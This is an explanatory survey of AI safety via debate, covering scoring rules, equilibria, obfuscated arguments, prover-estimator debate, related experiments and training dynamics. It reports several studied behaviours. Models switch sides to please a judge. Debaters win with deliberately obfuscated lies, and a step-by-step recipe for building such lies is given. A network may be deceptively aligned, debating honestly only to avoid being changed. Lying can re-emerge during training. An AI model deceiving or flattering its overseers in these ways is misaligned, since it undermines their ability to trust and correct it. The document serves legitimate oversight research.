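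Kovařík's position held up better. Under zero-sum scoring, a losing debater who keeps bluffing wastes the judge's time, but the opponent still has a reason to answer. Under Demski's payoffs, a lie can go unanswered because refuting it is too risky. But Demski was right that zero-sum scoring gives the loser no reason to be honest, and the MATS critic is an example of this.

### Why 99.99% beats an honest 98%

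Scoring by wins causes a different problem when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim deserves 98% confidence, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that the dishonest debater has the better answer whenever the claim is true, and so wins 98% of the time.

They fixed this with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. To score the dishonest debater, they divide the probability that debater gave to what happened by the probability the honest debater gave it, then take the logarithm.

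| The claim turns out to be | How often | Dishonest debater's score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | log₂(0.9999 / 0.98) = +0.029 |
| False | 2% | log₂(0.0001 / 0.02) = −7.644 |

On average the dishonest debater scores

0.98 × 0.029 − 0.02 × 7.644 = −0.124

The honest debater gains what the dishonest one loses, so the game is still zero-sum. The debaters must train to maximise their average score rather than their number of wins, since the dishonest one still comes out ahead in 98% of debates.

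Probabilities that depend on each other need a further rule. Suppose Alice says that A and B are both true and that together they rule out Bob's answer. Bob is sure of his answer, so he knows that A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have him assume that Alice's earlier answers are right when he responds to her later ones. He can then give A a 50% chance, and B no chance if A is true.

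This scoring rule is a good solution to overconfidence, but it requires a way to settle whether the claim was true. In a debate, the judge usually settles this, so the debaters learn to predict the judge's verdicts. Where the judge is consistently wrong, the rule rewards them for giving the same wrong answers.

### A game that may have no equilibrium

Debaters can be honest at equilibrium only if an equilibrium exists. Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination might leave the game without one. A dishonest debater has to give the same answers as its own saved copies, while keeping those answers hard to predict for an opponent that is also a copy of it.

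They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. A team loses if its players make different moves, and teammates can't secretly agree on a move. If Alice's team always plays rock, Bob's team can win by playing paper. If Alice and her teammate each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Bob's team can then always play rock and win seven times out of nine, when Alice's team fails to match or both its players choose scissors. But if Bob's team always plays rock, Alice's team should always play paper, so Bob's should switch to scissors, and so on. The best reply is always a fixed move, and every fixed move loses to another, so neither team has a strategy it should stick to.

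Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has one if the players can randomise. His theorem doesn't guarantee one here, because a team counts as one player but can't make a single secret random choice for both its members.

However, honest copies don't need a secret plan, because they can all tell the truth and it doesn't matter if the opponent predicts it. If honesty never did worse than break even, two honest debaters would be at an equilibrium. So in a debate game with no equilibrium, honesty sometimes loses, which would be a problem even if training converged.

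### What happens when models defend their own answers

Most experiments on debate tell each debater which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debates in which a model defends the answer it would give itself. The experiments used nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. Some questions came with a text that only the debaters could see. For others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

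With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with having no help, debate made most judges more accurate when the debaters could read a hidden text. Without a hidden text, it slightly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above some level of ability.

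More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw, and no scoring rule would have helped that debater.

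For the free-choice condition, Kenton and colleagues asked the model each question directly and treated its answer as the side it would choose. The model was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In consultancy with free choice, the judge was about equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not, and such a judge rewards wrong answers about as much as correct ones. With an opponent arguing the other side, the judge was somewhat less accurate when the model was right but much more accurate when the model was wrong.

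This trade-off is worthwhile for training, where the aim is to catch the model's errors, but it doesn't always improve overall accuracy. On questions with a hidden text, consultancy with free choice gave the more accurate verdicts, because the model was right 88% of the time and judges did well by agreeing with it.

The researchers in this experiment took debates with assigned sides and picked out the ones in which a debater happened to be defending its own answer, so no model chose a side in order to win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. Before each debate or consultancy, they described the judge to the model as someone likely to disagree with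 it, then asked which side it wanted to defend.

The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would have no opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they would have one. So an opponent doesn't reliably make models stick to what they believe. This weakens the idea that a user can trust a debater's opening answer without running the debate, at least on questions of opinion, because the model may have chosen it to suit the judge.

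The same study's finding that models are more persuasive when defending their own views is more encouraging, but the judge's opinions may be a simpler explanation for it. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective, yet it picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own opinions played a substantial part. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, the debaters would have won more often when defending those opinions, even if they argued no better.

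Their results also support Demski's worry about the last word. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously. However, each side spoke last equally often on average, so an advantage for the second speaker could have cancelled out.

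## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong, and therefore that her argument contains a mistake, without knowing which step to attack. Even a perfect scoring rule can't reward him for exposing a mistake he can't find. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated. They had no fix, and thought the problem might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

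Barnes and colleagues had described an early form of it that February as the "long computation problem." Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she had good reason to think that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, since any difference would let someone build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid flowing at a constant height has lower pressure where it moves faster. The principle seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, so its water should go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't say which step failed.

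A judge might have sided with the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but the team didn't want to depend on that. The judge would be comparing two large arguments in a field they didn't understand, whereas the rules were supposed to reduce the dispute to one small claim. The rules also treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a confusing enough argument could win.

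The same report explains how this could defeat the halving method. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that neither debater can count the primes exactly in a range of more than 1,000 numbers, though both can estimate the count well. Both also know the true total up to a billion, and Alice claims eight more than that. At each split, she starts from her estimates for the two halves and divides the excess evenly between them. If her estimates are good, her argument will contain only about eight errors, spread over roughly a million short ranges. Bob has to guess which half to challenge about 20 times before the ranges are short enough to count. He will reach one of the errors in about one debate in 130,000.

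### What the judge sees

An obfuscated argument has so many steps that a random check will probably miss the few false ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

This matters because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees almost the same debate whether the argument is honest or dishonest.

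| | Alice's conclusion is right | Alice's conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "A mistake is very unlikely" | "A mistake is very unlikely" |
| Bob | "There's a mistake, but I can't find it" | "There's a mistake, but I can't find it" |
| Steps the judge checks | Always correct | Almost always correct |

The judge could side with Alice unless Bob finds a mistake in her argument. That would be fair if the judge knew that Bob could find any mistake that existed. So Barnes and Christiano add to their definition the condition that an honest Alice can't convince the judge that Bob could do this. The claim may be false, or she may not know whether it's true. She may also know it's true for a reason she can't explain, such as an intuition from having seen many similar arguments.

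Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

### A number nobody can factor

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it is the product of two primes, but nobody has published them. This is possible because some tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. For instance, if p is any prime other than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation never uses its factors, 3 and 5.

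Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, who is honest, runs a primality test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely. Bob knows at least one of them is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range and factor the number in about a thousand steps. Alice can likewise respond to his proof by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

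Alice can use the same trick whenever Bob can prove that something exists but can't produce it. She divides the possibilities in two and says it isn't in either half, and Bob has to guess which half contains it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in a real debate. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in Bob's proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find one in Alice's argument. Bob could probably explain this to the judge. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't just check Bob's entire proof, which seems a fair question about a proof this short. Barnes and Christiano worried more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

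### One false claim in four

They also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false statement F. The notation P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false, such as that some enormous number has an even number of prime factors. She then claims A and A ⇒ F, which together imply the false statement F. If A is false, her first claim is false, and if A is true, her second claim is false, so Bob knows that exactly one is false but can't tell which.

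If the judge wants more support, Alice picks two more statements like A, called B and C, and makes four claims:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, and claims 3 and 4 together imply A ⇒ F. Again, only one is false.

| Is A true? | Is B or C true? | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
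| Yes | C is false | 4 |

Each row is equally likely, so Bob has a one in four chance of picking the false claim. Alice can repeat the trick as often as she likes, and each further level doubles the number of claims while leaving only one false. At a depth of ten there are 1,024 claims, so one random check finds the flaw about one time in a thousand. Alice doesn't have to write out every claim, because the debate follows a single path and she needs only about ten statements like A.

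Checking more claims, such as 100 of the 1,024, helps only a little. An honest argument always passes this check, but Alice's also passes 90% of the time. A judge who began at even odds and finds nothing wrong should therefore be only 53% confident that the argument is honest.

### The physics arguments

Real debates are rarely about statements as artificial as these, so Barnes and Christiano turned the trick into a general recipe for arguing in ordinary language:

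1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it's true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it has enough substance that, if it's false, assuming it would help you support your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.

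Alice repeats this many times. She may end up defending something that happens to be true. Otherwise, she collects many false claims that she is allowed to assume, and with enough of them she can easily defend a wrong answer.

The team used the recipe to build argument trees for its physics questions, including those about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easier way to locate the mistakes than checking every claim, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained one. As far as they could tell, they could build such trees for every physics question they had been studying.

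Barnes and Christiano also built parts of two honest argument trees for comparison. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. On the claims small enough to judge, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about 100% versus 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. So besides the dishonest arguments looking good, the honest ones were long and came down to differences too small for a judge to see.

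However, the people who built the dishonest trees also judged that the flaws were hard to find. One commenter noticed that in the debate about the ball, the honest side had spread its doubt evenly over all the claims, as if it knew only that the conclusion was wrong. The commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, and got the answer "Not systematically". Another physicist might have spotted the mistakes quickly, in which case the arguments would have been merely confusing. But in the same reply, the respondent warned that models might be better than people at inventing such arguments, so an experiment with people could also understate the problem.

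The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had many other ways to win. It became important once the structured rules and cross-examination had dealt with those.

### What limited debaters can prove

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, and its extension to NEXP through cross-examination, both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An unlimited Bob can work out whether A, B and C are true, so he always finds the false claim. The hope was that real debaters, with limited computing power, would have clever ways of representing a problem and could unpack just the parts of their reasoning that the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano had come to think this was too optimistic.

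They concluded that if the debaters can only run polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. A problem is in MA if an adviser (Merlin) can write a proof of any "yes" answer that a fast judge (Arthur) can check using random choices, with a small chance of error. The proof's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the question, so that Arthur has time to read it. MA is NP with coin flips added, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two classes are equal.

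That would remove most of the reason for having a debate. If the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write down, a model trained to imitate human judgments can check every step. A commenter similarly suggested that both debaters write out detailed arguments beforehand and then quote each other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how the team imagined running debates in practice, but covers only arguments of a manageable length.

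How serious this problem is depends on how many important questions have short arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought many didn't. A physicist can have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer and still be unable to write an argument in which a layperson could check every step. The physicist relies on concepts that take years to learn, and trusts them partly from experience. Translated into terms a layperson can follow, the argument may be so long and awkward that even the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it.

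Debate would still work for robust arguments, meaning ones that can only be wrong if many of their steps are wrong, because random checks would find a mistake fairly quickly. For everything else, Barnes and Christiano thought developers would need either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it by debate.

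### Could Bob just call the argument obfuscated?

An obvious reply is for Bob to debate whether Alice's argument is the kind whose flaw neither debater can find. The paper also suggested trying this next. But Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, he may have solved enough physics problems to feel that Alice's approach is messy and another would be cleaner, but he can't prove that feeling step by step. The argument only has to seem normal to the judge, so Bob's suspicion doesn't help unless he can explain it.

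Another commenter asked why amplification would have the same problem, given that it has no dishonest opponent. The reply was that a person might split a question into subquestions the model can't answer. The model would give plausible answers anyway, and the person would combine them into a wrong conclusion. Nobody could tell this from a good split with correct answers without checking the whole tree of subquestions. Amplification avoids the danger of someone deliberately choosing a bad split, but training rewards whatever looks right, so it could still favour bad splits by accident.

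### Writing out every step

The 2023 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. This guarantee is much better than the 2018 theorem's because, for debaters with realistic limits, it makes lying take more computation than refuting a lie.

The drawback is that an argument people can check can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the same research team, considers a model that has learned shortcuts people can't follow. In the extreme case, the model may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and the version people could check might be as long as the data itself.

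Recursion can make a debate shorter, but it also lets a debater claim to know the results of steps that neither debater can work out. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take 1,000 smaller steps. The full justification has a million steps. With recursion, Alice could write out only her own 1,000, let Bob pick one, and justify that one in another 1,000, for a total of 2,000. But if one of the results she claims is wrong and Bob doesn't know which, he has to check them all, and recursion loses its advantage.

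The post suggests testing whether Alice can do what she claims. If she says that a huge number has no factors in some range, Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy also claims to know that this number has no factors in that range, Bob can show the judge the two primes. This works only if Bob can make up problems that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't distinguish from real ones.

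Sometimes Bob can't easily make up a puzzle whose solution he already knows. If the puzzle must ask for an input that makes a scrambling function produce one fixed output, making up a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. It's easy when the puzzle can ask for any output, because Bob can pick the input first and then compute the output.

A commenter pointed out another weakness in Bob's test. The copy of Alice could just say that it doesn't know. Bob would then have to show that his test was about as hard as the original problem. The person who replied conceded that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through" and said that a better one was coming soon.

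### Making Bob estimate instead of search

That method was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe in plain language. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and it's up to her to show that his numbers are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that her answer is right.
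2. Alice breaks her claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. If his estimates for the subclaims imply that it was wrong in the direction she named, she gains points. If they imply the opposite, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. The number of points at stake grows by a fixed factor, larger than 2, in each round.
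6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses points depending on how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

The game is still zero-sum.

To see how this deals with an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice makes all four of the logical claims above at once. Bob knows that exactly one is false. He says that each has a 75% chance of being true, but that they can't all be true together. This fits his original estimate that F is false, so Alice can't accuse him of contradicting himself. She can only pick one of the four and say that 75% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 0.25 points, and if it's false, she loses 0.75. On average she gets

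0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying that 75% is too high would also gain her nothing on average, because she doesn't know where the flaw is and so can't improve on Bob's estimates. Hiding the flaw from herself doesn't help her.

Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob falsely says that her answer is wrong. If he keeps giving false estimates until the last round, the judge's verdict will prove him wrong. If he switches to accurate estimates before then, they'll contradict his earlier ones. Either way, Alice wins points in the round where this happens. If the stakes in four rounds are 1, 3, 9 and 27 points, winning the last round makes up for losing the first three, in which she can lose at most 13 points.

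*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every possibility equally likely, and corrects his estimates as long as Alice has some way to tell them from the truth. Only a limited number of corrections are necessary, so Bob doesn't need much more computing power than Alice.

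But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so this shows that Bob exists without giving a way to build him. The limit on his size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims Alice makes per round. It's about 2,000 times as high with ten subclaims as with five.

Another assumption is that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't handle. The assumption is reasonable when a model debates a copy of itself, but it means a trusted older model couldn't take Bob's place.

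### Honest arguments that lose as well

The strategy that protects Bob from obfuscated arguments also works against some honest ones. Suppose Alice correctly says that her answer follows from 1,000 true steps. Bob replies that one of the steps must be false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. His estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but his estimate for each step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him on any one step.

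Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim. Their main theorem uses a version of this condition in which the error must shrink by at least half between the subclaims and the main claim. If every subclaim is true but Bob is only 90% sure of each, he must still be at least 95% sure of the main claim.

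Most step-by-step proofs aren't like this. If an argument has ten necessary steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 35%. Arguments from several pieces of evidence do better. If three independent experiments each have a 90% chance of giving the right result, the majority will be right 97% of the time. The paper proves that with enough independent evidence for the claims people judge, Alice can always make her argument stable by using majority votes like this one.

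The rules don't check whether the evidence is independent, though. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty data amount to one piece of evidence. If the judge counts them as ten, the vote can make a false conclusion look very secure.

The paper also argues that stability affects only the method's usefulness, not its safety. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain an advantage. This is an important improvement on the earlier recursive debates, in which an obfuscated argument could make a judge believe something false. But developers will still need answers to questions that have no stable arguments, and may be tempted to get them from a less safe method.

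In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said she was really impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't believe the new rules solved the examples from 2020. She thought the difficulty had always been letting long honest arguments win. A judge who only wants to avoid being fooled can reject any argument that might be obfuscated.

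Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought that most people who knew about the problem would see the result as significant, because they hadn't realised that the problem need only harm honest arguments. Both have a point. The 2025 rules show how to stop obfuscated lies from winning without giving Bob unlimited computing power, which nobody had done for recursive debate. But they do this by treating the honest 1,000-step argument the same as the dishonest one, whereas Barnes and Christiano originally asked how to tell the two apart.

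### Is there a way to tell them apart?

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, since her recipe may not work for every claim and an honest debater may usually have a short, stable argument available. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation might be right about what a sentence means but have no argument that a person could follow.

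The other hope is for rules that can detect when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. The two sides in the RSA debate differ in this respect. Someone who understands the proof about the primality test can quickly check a step in it, but nobody can quickly tell whether a range contains a factor. Such rules would let a long, delicate argument win as long as the debaters understood it well enough to find mistakes. Irving agreed with her comment.

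*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that mathematical claims, where every step matters, could come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Debate would then handle claims that rest on noisy evidence, which are more likely to have stable arguments. This division would cover many of the 1,000-step arguments, but not the physics questions from 2020, which involve careful reasoning about concepts that nobody has written in a formal language.

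*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives simpler rules that apply to exactly the same problems as prover-estimator debate. Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and his honest strategy no longer depends on what Alice does.

But these rules don't let long honest arguments win either, because Alice loses if her conclusion depends on every one of many steps. No rules that use only people's verdicts can do much better, so the rules Barnes hopes for would probably need other information, such as how people reach their verdicts or how the debaters' knowledge fits together.

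### Looking for the problem in experiments

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), still listed obfuscated arguments among the problems with debate and called them an area of active research. Most debate experiments can provide little evidence about such arguments, including the trials with short stories, where a single quotation can settle a dispute.

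Irving said in his exchange with Barnes that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hoped for more trials with people and for sets of questions designed to expose it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard for success. If the aim is only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, researchers need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. A subtle flaw in a long argument would probably go unnoticed in such debates.

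Pfau proposed a debate over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step wouldn't expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence of naturalness would look like, which makes this debate a good test of whether stable arguments are common.

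*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes what it calls the first complete attempt to train models with the prover-estimator rules. Alice and Bob both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and debated answers to the QuALITY reading questions. Larger models stood in for the human judge and voted on the final claims. Bob trained to make his probabilities as accurate as possible. Alice got higher rewards for finding his errors and for arguments that led to correct answers. She trained once for every five times Bob did, so that he could keep up.

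The players failed to learn truthful reasoning and settled into strategies that either exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Even before training, Bob sometimes appeared to have a perfect score because he hadn't given a valid probability to mark.

Guan and Hou argue that model size alone doesn't explain the failure, and that ordinary training methods may not produce honesty even when the rewards favour it in theory. They may be right, but it's hard to rule out size as the cause when a model has trouble even stating a probability. Their rewards also differed from the theorem's, since they rewarded Bob for accuracy rather than for beating Alice.

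The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscation itself. Guan and Hou tracked the accuracy of Bob's estimates and the size of Alice's rewards, which don't show whether her arguments contained flaws that neither player could find. They also assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could easily answer the questions, and Alice has few ways to hide a mistake from Bob when the questions are that easy.

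## Will training produce the honest debaters the theory assumes?

Guan and Hou trained players under rules that closely followed ones that make honesty the best strategy in theory, but the players never learned to tell the truth. Proofs about debate assume perfect play, and training produces networks that play only fairly well. Three of the ten worries in the 2018 paper concern what training would produce. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added several more.

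### A good target and a network that pursues it

Hubinger (2020) compared debate with ten other proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asking the same four questions about each.

- Outer alignment: if a model really tried to score as well as possible in training, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will the model that comes out of training actually be trying to do that?
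- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system be good enough at what people want advanced AI to do?

Most criticisms of debate concern outer alignment, specifically whether honesty is the winning strategy. Hubinger thought this was an open question. He suspected, for instance, that positions with many parts are harder to defend even when they're true.

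Inner alignment is a separate problem. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger explained it as the difference between the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces, and the objective that the network learns internally. In debate, several objectives would earn the same score. A network might aim to give true answers and explain them well, or it might aim only to win. Or it might have an unrelated aim and debate honestly because it has worked out that developers would otherwise change it, which Hubinger calls deceptive alignment. Developers can't use a proof about the best strategy to tell these networks apart, because all of them play that strategy during training.

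Hubinger's version of debate therefore gives the debaters transparency tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a network. Each debater can inspect earlier copies of the other and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. Hubinger noted that the second debater has to defend a less likely answer and so must argue for things it doesn't believe. Developers would need a condition that allows this deception but rules out the dangerous kind. One possible condition is that debaters aim at nothing beyond the current debate, but Hubinger thought this might be hard to enforce.

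The other difficulty is that debaters need practice. They have to learn how to use the tools, that using them wins debates, and what deception looks like inside a network. Examples of catching deception seem to require deceptive networks, which developers are trying not to create.

The 2018 rules avoid the first difficulty, at least in principle, because they let both debaters give the same answer. The second is harder to avoid. Developers could practise catching small models built to deceive, but that skill might not carry over to a larger model whose aims are harder to detect.

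### What a complexity class can show

Hubinger's July 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* examines the theorems themselves and ranks proposals by the class of problems each can "access". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, a person can follow some fast procedure for giving feedback under which any model with a perfect training score answers correctly. The person may be unable to check the answer. The guarantee is only that the model will "always be correct at optimum".

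By this definition, debate accesses PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination accesses NEXP. One version of amplification, in which people can pass along references to texts too long for them to read, accesses every problem a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory, though no real network could solve them all. Hubinger also noted that without optimal play, debate reaches only NP, the class of problems whose answers the judge can check. This is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano later found for debaters with limited computing power.

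A commenter turned this into an argument against relying on such results:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that plays the equilibrium strategy.
4. The existing arguments for safety are about the equilibrium strategy, so they don't establish that any real system is safe.

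The argument assumes that P doesn't contain PSPACE, which nearly all complexity theorists believe. Another commenter replied that real models won't be optimal, but knowing what would happen if they were is still useful. Training methods that provably find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power deserve more trust than methods that don't. Hubinger accepted the argument's main point but didn't see it as bad news for debate. He thought researchers would have to find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

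The commenters also disagreed about whether P could stand for what people can do. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

The ranking was provisional, because each proof gives only a lower bound on what a proposal can reach. Within a week, a new proof moved the basic version of amplification from PSPACE up to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Amplification itself had not changed, so a proposal's place in the ranking is a poor reason to prefer it.

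Whatever class a proposal reaches, the theorem gives no information about a debater whose score is merely very good.

### Nearly optimal play may not be nearly honest

Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. They admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They also expected such debaters to behave differently depending on the judge's instructions, especially on how the judge weighs a better argument against the exposure of a flaw.

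The prime-counting debate shows what could go wrong. Suppose that in the 30-round dispute over the primes up to a billion, Bob picks the false half 95% of the time. His chance of being right in every round is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

so a lying Alice gets away with it in 79% of debates. To catch her 90% of the time, Bob would have to be right about 99.65% of the time in each round. Training Alice against the 95% Bob would reward her for lying, even though Bob plays almost perfectly.

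If Bob's mistakes were random, running the debate ten times would expose her at least once in about 91% of cases. But a network often makes the same mistake every time it is given the same question, and repeating the debate wouldn't correct those mistakes.

### Becoming honest, forgetting, and lying again

Even if training reaches honest play, it may not stay there. Irving and colleagues described a three-step cycle. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, two honest debaters each win half the time, and a liar beats an honest opponent unless caught.

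1. Early in training, both debaters lie often. Exposing a lie is an easy way to win, so they get good at it, until they catch 90% of lies. A lie now wins only one debate in ten, and training pushes both debaters towards honesty.
2. Lies become rare. If one debate in 1,000 contains a lie, 5,000 debates offer only five chances to practise catching one. The other 4,995 reward different skills, such as explaining a true answer clearly. As the network changes to improve those skills, the share of lies it catches drifts down to 40%.
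3. Now and then a debater tells a lie by chance. It wins 60% of the time, which is better than the 50% it gets from honesty, so training reinforces lying. Lies spread until catching them becomes worthwhile again.

Developers could easily miss such a cycle, because a debater that plays against copies of itself wins half its debates on average throughout.

One remedy is to train debaters against opponents saved from earlier in training, so that they keep encountering old lies. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't always work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool of past opponents, but later versions did well without one. Irving and colleagues also knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play.

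Kenton and colleagues looked for instability in their mathematics experiment by matching each player against opponents saved slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, the results were fairly steady, with no clear cycles.

This is encouraging, but their experiment doesn't test the second step of the cycle well. Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so Bob always had real mistakes to find. Forgetting becomes likely when mistakes are rare, which is also when developers would be most inclined to trust the system. The comparisons also used opponents only 5% of the training run apart, which wouldn't show whether a late Bob could still catch the kinds of mistakes Alice made early in training.

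### No credit for lying less

Barnes and colleagues described a problem earlier in training, before either debater is honest. Their judge assumed that at least one debater never lies. Such a judge may not reliably prefer a debater who lies a little to one who lies a lot. Training improves a network through many small changes, and it can't reinforce small steps towards honesty if the judge doesn't reward them.

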